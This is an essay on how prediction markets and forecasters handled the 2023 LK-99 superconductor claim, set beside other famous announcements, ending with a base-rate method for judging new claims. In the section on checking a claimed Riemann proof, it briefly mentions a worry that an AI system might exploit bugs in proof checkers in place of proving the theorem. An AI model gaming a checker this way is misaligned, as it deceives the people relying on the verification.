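The preprints are dated Saturday, 22 July, but few people noticed them until Tuesday, 25 July. That day Alex Kaplan, who ran a frozen coffee company and had studied physics as an undergraduate at Princeton, posted a tweet about LK-99 that has had about 30 million views. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel recounts what followed in *LK-99 as a cautionary tale for prediction markets*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. A Manifold market opened the same day and briefly reached almost 90 percent, perhaps because hardly anyone had traded yet. It then settled at a lower price for about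 a week.

Specialists were mostly waiting for the first tests. To make LK-99, a laboratory bakes lead oxide with lead sulfate for 24 hours, bakes copper with phosphorus for 48 hours, then grinds the two products together and heats them in a sealed tube at 925 °C for 5 to 20 hours. The first two steps can run side by side, so the process needs less than three days of furnace time. The chemist Derek Lowe predicted on 26 July that the claim would either collapse very quickly or be quickly vindicated. Nigel Hussey, a superconductivity researcher at the University of Bristol, told Physics World that the claim was "simply sensational" for the time being, and that a successful replication would make it a sensational breakthrough.

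The authors were also quarrelling. Hyun-Tak Kim, who had submitted the second preprint, told New Scientist on 26 July that the first contained "many defects" and that a colleague, Young-Wan Kwon, had posted it without permission. The quarrel made the papers' poor quality slightly less damning, since a team rushing to publish might present good data badly, but it didn't make the data any stronger.

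Forecasters were unsure how soon a test would appear. Metaculus' *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published* (2023) opened on 29 July with a deadline of 4 August, and the community put the chance of publication by then at 52 percent. An attempted replication was published within three days of the question opening.

On 31 July, Kapil Kumar and colleagues at India's National Physical Laboratory posted the first replication attempt. X-rays showed that their sample had the right crystal structure, but the team did not find the strong diamagnetism the Koreans had reported. The next day, Metaculus resolved its question about the first attempt as "no".

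This was a single quick attempt, so it should have lowered the forecasts only moderately. But the price on Manifold rose sharply that night because of a theoretical paper.

Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had calculated how electrons would behave in LK-99 if copper atoms replaced some of the lead. She found "flat bands", ranges of states in which an electron's energy hardly changes with its momentum. Electrons in these states interact strongly, and several known families of high-temperature superconductors have flat bands. But the bands appeared only when copper took one of two positions in the crystal, and copper would more easily settle in the other. Griffin noted in her paper that this would make a good sample hard to produce.

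Kaplan tweeted about the calculation at 10:52 pm. Hoel says Manifold was at 66 percent at 11 pm, and guesses that practically nobody betting then could understand the paper.

The calculation was evidence, but probably not enough to justify a price of 66 percent. A simulation specialist, one of the physicists who answered Yudkowsky, said that the same feature occurs in many materials that superconduct only at around 20 degrees above absolute zero, and in some where another effect suppresses superconductivity entirely. Raising a forecast from one in three, roughly where Manifold stood two days later, to 66 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 4. The specialist called the evidence favourable "but very weak", which suggests a ratio not much above 1.

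On 1 August, a team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China posted a video of a tiny flake tilting up over a magnet. By the next day it was the most viewed video on the video site Bilibili. According to one news report from this time, a prediction market stood at 60 percent. Diamagnetic and ferromagnetic flakes can tilt in the same way, so the video mainly showed that the Korean recipe could produce something that responded to magnets. Most of the other levitation videos then spreading online turned out to be fake.

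Accounts disagree about how high prices went. Hoel put them at 60 to 70 percent on most major markets around 1 August. Alexander later described highs in the 40s, and in the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi. A Manifold employee, replying to Hoel in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, recalled that the price had stayed "well below 40%". Brief spikes may explain most of the difference, because a spike that lasts an hour is easy to miss on a chart covering several weeks.

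Hoel's figure cannot include Kalshi, which had not yet opened its market. On 2 August the links digest of Roots of Progress (2023), an organisation that writes about technological progress, listed Kalshi's market as "coming soon". Kalshi's peak must have come later, when the probability on Manifold had already fallen to about one in three.

### 2 to 16 August: the explanation

The Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics formed its verification committee on 2 August, led by Chang-Young Kim of Seoul National University. The committee found no support for superconductivity in either preprint or the videos. When it asked the LK-99 team for a good sample, the team said it would provide one only after a journal had finished reviewing its paper, which could take months. A team with a working sample might give the same answer, but it would have more to gain by sharing than a team without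 one.

The nearest thing to a positive result came from Southeast University in China. One of the university's four attempts produced a flake whose resistance fell below 10 millionths of an ohm, the least the instruments could detect, but only at temperatures below −163 °C. The group saw no Meissner effect. Even if the flake had been a superconductor, it would have needed cooling, like many superconductors physicists already had.

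Saleem, in *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor*, reported that Polymarket's price was 26 percent by about 4 August. Saleem thought this was too low, counting at least five successful replications, and suggested that bettors might be waiting for larger samples. Bry (2023), in *Betting Market Heats Up Over Room-Temperature Superconductor*, put the total wagered in the Polymarket market at over $1 million.

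The explanation for LK-99 came from chemistry. The chemical equation for the published recipe does not balance. In one balanced version, the reaction produces five units of copper sulfide for each unit of LK-99, along with leftover copper and lead. Copper sulfide would then make up about a fifth of the product by weight.

Copper sulfide changes its crystal structure at a little over 100 °C. As it cools through this point, its resistance drops sharply, and its heat capacity shows a peak like one a new superconductor might produce. The Korean team had reported a sudden drop in resistance at almost exactly this temperature, and Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature. Shilin Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences then measured pure copper sulfide and samples of LK-99 that contained it. Their 8 August preprint reported a sharp drop in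 resistance near 385 K (112 °C) that looked like a superconducting transition, but the resistance never reached zero.

Two days earlier, a group at Peking University had explained the levitation. Some of its own flakes half floated over a magnet just as the Korean sample did, and those flakes were ferromagnetic. All the original evidence could now be explained without a superconductor, since copper sulfide accounted for the resistance and ferromagnetism accounted for the levitation in the videos.

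Traders had largely reached the same conclusion by 9 August, when Roots of Progress reported that Kalshi and Manifold "have tanked". On 11 August, Pascal Puphal and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart reported the most direct test. They had grown pure single crystals of LK-99, which were purple and did not superconduct. The crystals were insulators, with resistance in the millions of ohms.

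Supporters of LK-99 could blame any failed replication on a bad sample, just as supporters of Fleischmann and Pons had defended cold fusion for years by saying that the palladium held too little deuterium. Growing a pure crystal dealt with this defence, because if purer samples conduct worse, the impurities were responsible for the interesting behaviour.

By mid-August, more than 15 laboratories had failed to find superconductivity in LK-99, although no journal had yet reviewed any of their papers. *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests* (Harris, 2023) reported the failures on 15 August, and *Nature* published its account the next day.

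A few groups, mainly in China, continued to report unusual magnetic behaviour in modified versions of LK-99, including one with added sulfur. In 2026, work on samples of the same family traced their magnetic anomalies to copper sulfide as well.

Manifold's market still stood at 5 percent on 29 August and had more than 5,000 traders by then, according to Manifold's *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor* (2023). That price probably overstates how many people still believed in LK-99. The market didn't resolve as "no" until January 2025, so someone who bought "no" at 95 would have waited 16 months to receive 100, and few traders had much reason to push the price to zero.

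### What the Metaculus scores measure

Metaculus published scores for its community's forecasts on LK-99, but they are a poor measure of how well the community judged the claim when it was new. On Metaculus's baseline scale, always forecasting 50 percent earns 0 and always being certain of the right outcome earns 100. The community scored 1.3 on the first-replication question and 98.1 on the question about peer-reviewed replications, which could be misread as bad forecasting on the first and brilliant forecasting on the second.

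The first score is so low mainly because the question closed after six days instead of the planned 341. The community's last forecast was 10 percent, which is worth about 85 points on a question that resolves as "no". But Metaculus probably spread the score over the planned lifetime, in which case a 10 percent forecast held for six days would earn only about 1.5 points.

The second score has the opposite problem. That question opened on 1 August 2023 and Metaculus did not resolve it until January 2025, so for most of the time it was open, everyone knew that LK-99 had failed. Someone who said 50 percent for the first two weeks and 0.1 percent for the remaining 72 would still have scored about 97. Judging how forecasters handle new claims would require scoring the first days separately.

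### Did the markets follow the excitement?

At the end of July, Alexander had taken the agreement between the two big markets as a sign that they were working. Four weeks later, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) called the markets "dumb" for following media excitement when the best physicists Alexander knew were very sceptical.

Alexander's first piece of evidence is that he bet against LK-99 and won. This is weak on its own, because a single outcome can rarely show that a forecast of 40 percent was foolish. Suppose one person thinks the right price was 10 percent and another thinks it was 40. The first would have given LK-99 a 90 percent chance of failing and the second 60 percent, so the failure favours the first view by only 1.5 to 1.

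The list of who bet on which side is more persuasive. Alexander found that the largest bets on "no" at Manifold came from its co-founders, its most successful traders and a forecaster with an outstanding record. The largest "yes" bettors had no comparable qualifications. The Manifold employee who replied to Hoel agreed that the market had been "consistently overoptimistic", and had made the largest overall profit in it by betting against LK-99. The employee said that twice as many traders bet on "yes" as on "no", and that most of the optimism came from newcomers from Twitter.

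Hoel's timeline is also good evidence for Alexander's view. Google searches for superconductivity and the Manifold price peaked on the same days, and the price jump on 31 July came within minutes of a tweet. Hoel adds that a peer-reviewed claim of room-temperature superconductivity, published in *Nature* that March, never reached such prices. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the March claim came from Ranga Dias's group, which had already had one superconductivity paper retracted.

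The market prices helped to spread the excitement. Manifold (2023) told its investors that changes in its probabilities had become news and brought in more users, with 277,000 visitors in 30 days. So the agreement between markets that Alexander had welcomed in July was weak evidence that their prices were accurate. Traders in two markets can reach similar prices because both groups have weighed the evidence well, or because they are reading the same tweets and watching each other's prices.

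The markets can reasonably be defended too. Almost any solid-state chemistry laboratory could test LK-99 within a week, which was not true of earlier claims. A team that had invented its data would be foolish to publish a recipe that was so easy to test, so fraud was less likely than usual. Honest error was still quite possible, though, and was a more common reason than fraud for such claims to fail.

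The rush by teams across China to make LK-99 is no reason for a higher probability, although defenders of the markets also take it as a sign that experts found the material plausible. So many people tested it because a room-temperature superconductor would be very valuable. A laboratory with a furnace and some lead oxide would sensibly try the recipe even at odds of 50 to 1 against.

Expert opinion was less uniform than Alexander suggests, and there was no authoritative probability from the field that week. Lowe, a chemist who works on drugs rather than superconductors, was "guardedly optimistic" on 1 August. Casey Handmer, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics, had no strong intuition either way.

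Market prices also corrected fairly fast. Manifold's price fell from 66 percent to about a third in two days and had collapsed a week later, before anyone had made a pure crystal of LK-99. Around 4 August, Polymarket traders were considerably more sceptical than Saleem's article, which suggests that prices didn't simply reflect media coverage.

Alexander seems right about the peaks. Nothing learned on the night of 31 July justified a probability near two in three, and the first replication had just failed. For much of the following week, the probability was between a quarter and a third. Whether that was also too high depends on how often such claims have proved true in the past.

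If the price was wrong, sceptics should have been able to profit by correcting it. Some did, but they faced obstacles. Manifold's currency could not be turned into cash. A settlement with the US regulator barred Americans from Polymarket, and everyone else had to use cryptocurrency. Kalshi opened its market after the peak, and Alexander could not deposit money fast enough to bet more than $100, and made about $30.

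### Hanson's proposal and the markets on published studies

The economist Robin Hanson had argued for markets like these in a 1990 paper called *Could Gambling Save Science?*, using cold fusion as an example. He complained that academic life rewards people for being popular rather than right. If scientists bet on disputed claims, he argued, exaggeration would cost them money, and the odds would show outsiders what informed people really believed. Newspaper readers in the spring of 1989 could then have seen a probability for cold fusion instead of just reports of press conferences.

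LK-99 was close to the case Hanson had imagined, and it supports only part of the argument. People who bought "yes" at 60 lost money, so exaggeration did have a cost. But a market price averages people's opinions, weighted by how much they bet. It represents informed opinion only if informed people supply most of the money, and for about a week they did not.

Markets have done better when researchers designed them to predict whether scientific findings would replicate. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, gave psychologists money to bet on published findings in their field. Counting a price above 50 percent as a forecast that the finding would replicate, the markets were right for 71 percent of the 41 findings with a completed replication. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) later pooled four such projects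 in *Predicting replicability* and found that the markets were right for 73 percent of 103 findings.

Bettors in those markets had a much easier task than LK-99 traders. They were researchers in or near the field. Each finding was due for one planned replication, usually with a large sample, which left little room to argue about what counted. A fair share of the findings held up, so bettors had to separate stronger ordinary results from weaker ones, not estimate the probability of something that had never happened. The markets' 73 percent accuracy on findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a room-temperature superconductor.

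Gordon and colleagues also compared the markets with simple surveys of the same kinds of experts. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and average survey answers had a correlation of 0.56, so the accuracy seems to have come mostly from choosing the right people, and trading added little. A quick poll of 30 superconductivity researchers on the night of 31 July 2023 would probably have been a better guide to LK-99 than the price on Manifold.

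## How often such announcements turn out to be true

Five of the 15 settled announcements in the table below were true. That one-in-three rate is not a base rate for the next announcement, because these are famous cases, not a random sample. They are more useful for seeing which features of an announcement correlate with its being true and which affect only how long people argue about it.

The third column runs from the announcement until a confirmation, withdrawal, retraction or official finding had persuaded most informed people.

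| Announced | Claim | Time to settlement | Verdict | Cause or deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | Powered flight by the Wright brothers | Over 4½ years | True | Public flights in France |
| March 1951 | Controlled fusion in Argentina | About 18 months | False | Inspectors found no nuclear reactions |
| January 1958 | Fusion in a hot gas in Britain's ZETA machine | Under 4 months | False | Honest error about the neutrons |
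| September 1986 | A copper oxide that superconducts near −243 °C | About 3 months | True | Other laboratories made it |
| February 1987 | A copper oxide that superconducts at −180 °C | Weeks | True | Other laboratories made it |
| March 1989 | Cold fusion | About 8 months | False | Mostly faulty measurements |
| February 2004 | Stem cells from a cloned human embryo | 23 months | False | Fraud |
| March 2018 | Majorana quasiparticles in a nanowire | 3 years | Withdrawn | Selective use of data |
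| September 2018 | Michael Atiyah's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A week or so | False | The argument failed |
| October 2020 | Ranga Dias's first room-temperature superconductor | 23 months | Withdrawn | Unreliable data, later a misconduct finding |
| December 2022 | Fusion ignition | Almost at once | True | Outside review, then a repeat |
| March 2023 | Dias's second room-temperature superconductor | 8 months | Withdrawn | Unreliable data, later a misconduct finding |
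| July 2023 | LK-99 | 3 weeks | False | Impurities and ordinary magnetism |
| February 2025 | Microsoft's Majorana 1 chip | Unsettled after 21 months | Contested | Only Microsoft makes the chip |
| October 2025 | GPT-5's solutions to open Erdős problems | About a day | False | Overstatement |
| November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A day | True | Several programs checked the proof |

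President Juan Perón announced the Argentine result on behalf of Ronald Richter, a physicist with a secret laboratory on a lake island in Patagonia, and closed the project after the inspectors reported. Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University followed his 2004 paper with another in 2005, on 11 stem cell lines matched to patients. The university's investigators found that both papers were based on fabricated data. Other scientists did obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, nine years after the false announcement.

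The ignition result came from the National Ignition Facility in California, where lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule and fusion released 3.15. The laboratory had outside experts review the data before announcing the result, and it repeated the feat the next summer. No serious critic disputed the measurement, but people argued about what it meant, since the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

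### Prestige and publication

Harwell, the British laboratory that later tested cold fusion, made a false fusion claim in 1958. Its ZETA machine was a ring-shaped tube in which a huge electric current squeezed and heated deuterium gas. From August 1957 the gas gave off neutrons, as expected if it was hot enough for nuclei to fuse in random collisions. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director and a Nobel laureate, told the press in January 1958 that he was 90 percent certain the neutrons came from such fusion.

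The accompanying paper in *Nature* was more careful. It explained that confirming the claim required measuring the energy and direction of the neutrons, and that ZETA did not yet produce enough of them to do this accurately. Basil Rose and colleagues at Harwell later made the measurement and found that neutrons leaving in the direction of the current had more energy than those leaving the opposite way, which should not happen in a gas whose nuclei move at random. The machine was accelerating a few nuclei along the tube, and these were hitting others. The fusion was real, but it was almost no evidence of whether the gas was hot enough to lead to a power station. Harwell withdrew the claim in May. Anyone who had adopted Cockcroft's 90 percent would have received a Brier penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for saying 50 percent.

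The Wright brothers had almost none of Harwell's advantages. They ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio. Nine days before their first flights, a government-funded aircraft built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, crashed into the Potomac. On 17 December 1903 the brothers made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. By October 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour and cover 24 miles. Then they stopped flying until 1908 and refused to show the machine to buyers who had not signed a contract, because they feared that anyone who saw it might copy it.

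Scientific American concluded in January 1906 that the Wright brothers' long flights were probably a fable, because American reporters would surely have found out about them. The argument was reasonable, but the magazine could test it for the cost of postage. It wrote to 17 people said to have seen the flights, received 11 replies, and printed their confirmation in April. Much of Europe stayed sceptical until Wilbur Wright flew in front of a crowd near Le Mans in August 1908.

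Secrecy usually counts against a claim, and the LK-99 team's reluctance to hand over a sample was a bad sign. But inventors with something to sell may also hide a machine that works, so secrecy is weaker evidence when the announcer has a commercial motive.

Publication in a leading journal doesn't separate the true claims from the false ones either. Five of the ten failed claims in the table appeared in *Nature* or *Science*: ZETA, Hwang's stem cells, the 2018 Majorana paper and both of Dias's superconductors. None of the five true ones first appeared in either journal. Bednorz and Müller's report on the first copper-oxide superconductor came out in *Zeitschrift für Physik B*, a respectable but much less prominent journal, under a title that began with the word "Possible". This evidence doesn't make publication in *Nature* a warning sign, because retracted *Nature* papers are more likely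 to become famous than sound ones. Still, referees seldom repeat the experiment, and they have little chance of spotting invented data that look plausible.

Prestige has misled people in mathematics too. In September 2018 Sir Michael Atiyah, who had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, gave a lecture in Heidelberg presenting what he said was a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A blog post from that day, *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function*, said that anyone else making this claim would immediately have been dismissed as a crank. A week later AMS's *On Michael Atiyah and the Riemann Hypothesis* (2018) reported only that some people had doubts. Colleagues had stronger doubts in private but did not want to embarrass him in public. Such politeness can make expert opinion look more divided than it is.

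Atiyah's recent record was more informative than his medals. He had claimed another famous result not long before, and other mathematicians had found errors in his proof. Dias had also already had a paper retracted when he announced his second superconductor. But a bad record doesn't prove that a new claim is false. Louis de Branges had announced several faulty proofs before he proved the Bieberbach conjecture, a problem in complex analysis, in 1984. Many mathematicians hesitated to read the proof until a seminar in Leningrad confirmed that it was right. He later claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians never accepted that proof.

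### Claims that outsiders can check

A true claim can be confirmed quickly when the test is easy, as happened with the copper oxides. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported signs of superconductivity at about 30 degrees above absolute zero. The record had been 23 degrees since 1973. Their paper showed a drop in resistance but not the Meissner effect, so a cautious reader could have grouped it with other unconfirmed reports of superconductivity. By the end of the year, a group at the University of Tokyo had made the material and found the effect.

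Paul Chu of the University of Houston and Maw-Kuen Wu of the University of Alabama in Huntsville then found a related compound that superconducts at 93 degrees above absolute zero, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can maintain. Chu announced this on 16 February 1987 but withheld the formula until the paper appeared two weeks later. His submitted manuscript had named ytterbium instead of yttrium, which he blamed on a typing error, and rumours of the wrong element spread. Even so, laboratories in several countries had the right compound within weeks. Thousands of physicists crowded into a meeting in New York on 18 March to compare results.

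The claim that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor took about as long to settle, but it turned out to be false. Both claims were settled quickly because the materials were cheap to make, needing little more than a furnace and some common powders.

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis are probably the really important claims that get settled fastest. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and that almost all are wrong. A web catalogue called *proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* lists dozens. One entry concerns a Nigerian mathematician whom newspapers around the world credited with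 a proof in November 2015, although the abstract of his conference talk did not claim one.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis," he wrote, referring to Anthropic's AI model. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quoted the sentence the same day under the heading "Huge news, if true". Alpöge had released the claimed proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step in a proof follows from definitions and earlier steps. His attempt at a version for human readers had passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026).

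Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks, with times (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code finished compiling without errors at 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. A proof checker written independently of Lean's own accepted the whole proof at 19:05, and a second did so at 21:19, while Lean's official checker was still running. Older versions of two checkers had stopped without a result because they could not handle one type of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded these as "declined" rather than as rejections. Newspapers in 1989 seldom distinguished between inconclusive and negative results when they reported failed cold fusion experiments.

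The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves that statement and not an easier one. Several checkers, including Lean's official one, accepted the proof.

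The step about the statement is easy to overlook, but code can compile and still prove the wrong theorem, or assume something equivalent to the conclusion. In April 2025 a member of the Lean forum, Logan (2025), offered a formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 modules that, he wrote, compiled fully and left no gaps. He added that he was "not claiming anything final", and the hypothesis stayed open for another 19 months.

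Checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026, when people used AI to find bugs in Lean's own checker and in others. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. It therefore matters that programmers wrote the checkers separately, and that Joachim Breitner's checker, the one that finished at 21:19, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. Anyone with a large machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory could run Breitner's checker on the proof in under four minutes.

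Several mathematicians were unhappy with the release. Romero reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it, and that Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought a readable account should have come first. These complaints are about explanation, so they give a forecaster no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

Checking a proof by computer used to take far too much work for most announcements. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that formalising a 166-page paper by OpenAI, on the equations of fluid flow, would have taken people about 132,800 hours, or 800 hours a page. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Now that formal proofs can be produced this quickly, forecasters have a mild reason to doubt a famous result that a mathematician announces with the help of AI but without a formal proof.

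In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The claim was quickly refuted. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that other people had already published. Bloom could settle the matter without running a test because he knew what the label meant. Weil deleted the post.

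### Microsoft's Majorana chip

Microsoft wants to build a quantum computer out of Majorana quasiparticles, which are collective states of electrons that should form at the ends of a very cold superconducting wire. Theory predicts that quantum bits, or qubits, made from them would resist the noise that causes errors in other designs. Microsoft's claim is hard to settle because imperfections in the wire can produce electrical signals like those of the quasiparticles, which makes it difficult to show that the quasiparticles are there.

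In 2018, a team at Delft in the Netherlands, working with Microsoft, published a paper in *Nature* reporting a signature of Majorana quasiparticles. Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh and Vincent Mourik, a former member of the Delft group, obtained more of the data and found that the published part was misleading. Experts whom the university consulted found no fabrication, but they thought the team had got caught up in the excitement and selected the data that fitted its claim. *Nature* published the retraction in March 2021.

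In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called the first quantum processor to use topological qubits, the noise-resistant kind. A paper published in *Nature* the same day reported measuring whether the number of electrons in a device was even or odd, a step such a qubit would need. The journal's editors added a note to the published referee reports saying that the results were not evidence of Majorana quasiparticles. As with cold fusion, the announcement went well beyond what the paper supported, though here anyone who read the referee reports could see the difference on the first day.

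Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, challenged the test that Microsoft uses to decide whether a device is in the right state. His *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* (2025) argues that the test has no consistent definition of what it detects, and that Microsoft ran different code on simulated data than on experimental data. His *Comment on "Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs-Al hybrid devices"* (2025) reports that the test's result for the regions measured in the *Nature* paper changed with the range of magnetic fields in the data. Legg also examined conductance data that Microsoft had released but left out of the paper. He found disorder and no clear energy gap, which is a range of energies that electrons in a superconducting wire should be unable to take.

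On 2 June 2026 Microsoft announced Majorana 2, which uses lead instead of aluminium as the superconductor, and moved its target for a practical machine to 2029. The company says the new qubit lasts between 20 seconds and a minute. *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* (Howlett, 2026) reports that some outside experts thought the technology had never worked. Three weeks after the announcement, *Nature* published a formal critique by Legg together with Microsoft's reply. Frolov said in *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up* (Howlett, 2026) that the criticised paper probably needed to be retracted, while Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, said "We stand by our results". In August physicists were still working on how to tell the two kinds of wire apart (*Distinguishing Quantum Capacitance Signatures of a Topological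 Majorana Wire*, 2026).

Microsoft's best argument is that DARPA, the US military's research agency, moved the company into the final phase of its programme for assessing quantum computers after seeing unpublished results. This is evidence in Microsoft's favour, since DARPA's experts saw more than Legg could. But the programme assesses whether a company could build a useful quantum computer by 2033, not whether Majorana 1 contained a topological qubit in February 2025, and the public cannot examine what persuaded the agency. Microsoft has since agreed to give DARPA on-site access to its latest hardware at a new centre in Maryland, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet*.

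A visit like this has settled a dispute before. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that their tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, had reached temperatures far above those of its Western rivals. British physicists, who remembered ZETA, had doubts, so a team from Britain's Culham laboratory took its own laser equipment to Moscow and measured the temperature. The team's published measurements confirmed the Soviet figures, and much of the world's fusion research switched to tokamaks. If DARPA's people also publish their measurements, the Majorana question could be settled fairly soon; otherwise it may stay open for years.

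### Choosing the comparison class

A base rate depends on which past announcements a forecaster counts. The settled cases in the table above already give very different answers.

| Comparison class | True | Settled | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the announcements | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| New superconductors | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Room-temperature superconductors | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Fusion | 1 | 4 | 25% |

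Counting the Soviet tokamak would raise the share of fusion announcements that proved true from one in four to two in five. Its inclusion is debatable because the Soviet physicists claimed to have reached a high temperature, not to have built a working source of energy.

The base rate for superconductor claims depends on which claims are counted. Physicists know of thousands of superconducting compounds, nearly all of which work only in extreme cold, and when a competent group reports another one it is usually right. Claims of a record temperature have a mixed history. Those for copper oxides and some hydrogen compounds under enormous pressure held up, but many others failed when rechecked. No claim of superconductivity at room temperature has held up so far. A forecaster assessing LK-99 in July 2023 could therefore have started from "most are true" or "none ever has been", depending on whether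 they classed it as a new superconductor or a room-temperature one.

The narrower class is better here because it captures the reason for doubt. A room-temperature superconductor would have to work at a much higher temperature than the known materials, and common faults such as bad contacts and magnetic impurities can produce a false signal without any cooling. None of the three claims in this class turned out to be true, so even the market probability of a quarter to a third for LK-99 in early August looks too high. Three cases are too few, however, to show that the true rate is zero.

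Forecasters can also narrow a class too far. Someone who wants to believe a claim can always find a description that fits both it and a few past successes, so it's best to choose the class before looking up how its members turned out. Its defining features should plausibly affect the chance of error. For the Riemann proof, "claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis" gave odds of well under one in a hundred. "Claimed proofs that several independent programs have checked against the standard statement" had few members, but excluded nearly every way earlier attempts had gone wrong. By the evening of 20 November, the second class was clearly the right one.

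Base rates can also go out of date. After the GPT-5 episode, a forecaster might reasonably have put a low probability on the next announcement that AI had solved a famous open problem. Thirteen months later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Much the same people were making such announcements, but the models and the means of checking their results had improved a great deal.

Any list of remembered announcements leaves out many failures and quick successes. Most failures are forgotten. Hardly anyone remembers the mechanical engineer from Kazakhstan who claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2013, and a laboratory that finds its own mistake before the press arrives never gets on a list. Quick successes are left out because there was no dispute to remember. In January 2001, Japanese physicists announced that magnesium diboride, a cheap compound that chemists had known for decades,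 superconducts at 39 degrees above absolute zero. Other groups confirmed it within weeks, and it now rarely comes up in discussions of bold claims in physics. The missing failures make announcements look more reliable than they are, while the missing successes have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between fields, since amateurs can send out proofs of the Riemann hypothesis far more easily than they can announce fusion ignition.

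## Estimating the probability that a new announcement is true

No announcement of a room-temperature superconductor has yet proved true, so past cases give a base rate of zero. A forecaster can't start from zero, because no likelihood ratio, however large, would ever raise it. A better starting point is how often people make such announcements. If they announce true discoveries at a rate of λ a year and false ones at a rate of μ a year, then for any new announcement:

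odds of being true = λ ÷ μ

Suppose there is one true discovery every 50 years (λ = 0.02) and one false alarm every two years (μ = 0.5). Over a thousand years, there would be about 20 true announcements and 500 false ones. The odds that a new announcement is true are therefore 1 to 25, a probability of about 4 percent.

A forecaster can estimate μ by counting only failed announcements that were similarly prominent to the new one. Adding every obscure preprint would make a claim from an established laboratory look less likely than it should. With no successes to count, the forecaster has to derive λ from their own forecast of when the breakthrough will arrive. A rate of 0.02 a year implies an 18 percent chance of arrival within ten years. A forecaster who puts that chance at 50 percent is in effect using a λ of about 0.07, and should start with a 12 percent probability that the announcement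 is true.

Both rates are rough estimates. If λ is between 0.005 and 0.05, the starting probability is between 1 and 9 percent. But a starting probability of 45 percent would require a λ of about 0.4, which means a real discovery of a room-temperature superconductor every two and a half years.

### Adjusting for the particular claim

The forecaster then multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each informative feature of the announcement. The percentages in this table are invented to show how the adjustment works.

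| Feature | True claims that have it | False claims that have it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with well-tested physics | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Reports no control experiments | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Comes with a full recipe | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| An author disowns the paper | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

The LK-99 team published a recipe, and one of its members complained about the first paper. With these figures, the recipe and the complaint cancel out, so the probability that the claim is true stays at 4 percent. Cold fusion conflicted with nuclear physics, and the team that announced it reported no controls with ordinary water. Those two features would lower the same starting odds to 1 to 625, or a probability of 0.16 percent.

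Forecasters can easily count the same sign twice. Suppose a paper has poor graphs, with a ratio of 0.4, and a co-author then disowns it because of the graphs, which would normally have a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the two ratios would be a mistake, since a reader who has seen the graphs learns little from the complaint. The ratio for the second sign should compare how often it appears in true and false claims *that already have the first sign*, and here that is probably close to 1. A feature that defines the comparison class also needs no further adjustment. If μ counts only claims of room-temperature superconductivity, it already accounts for how unusual that temperature is.

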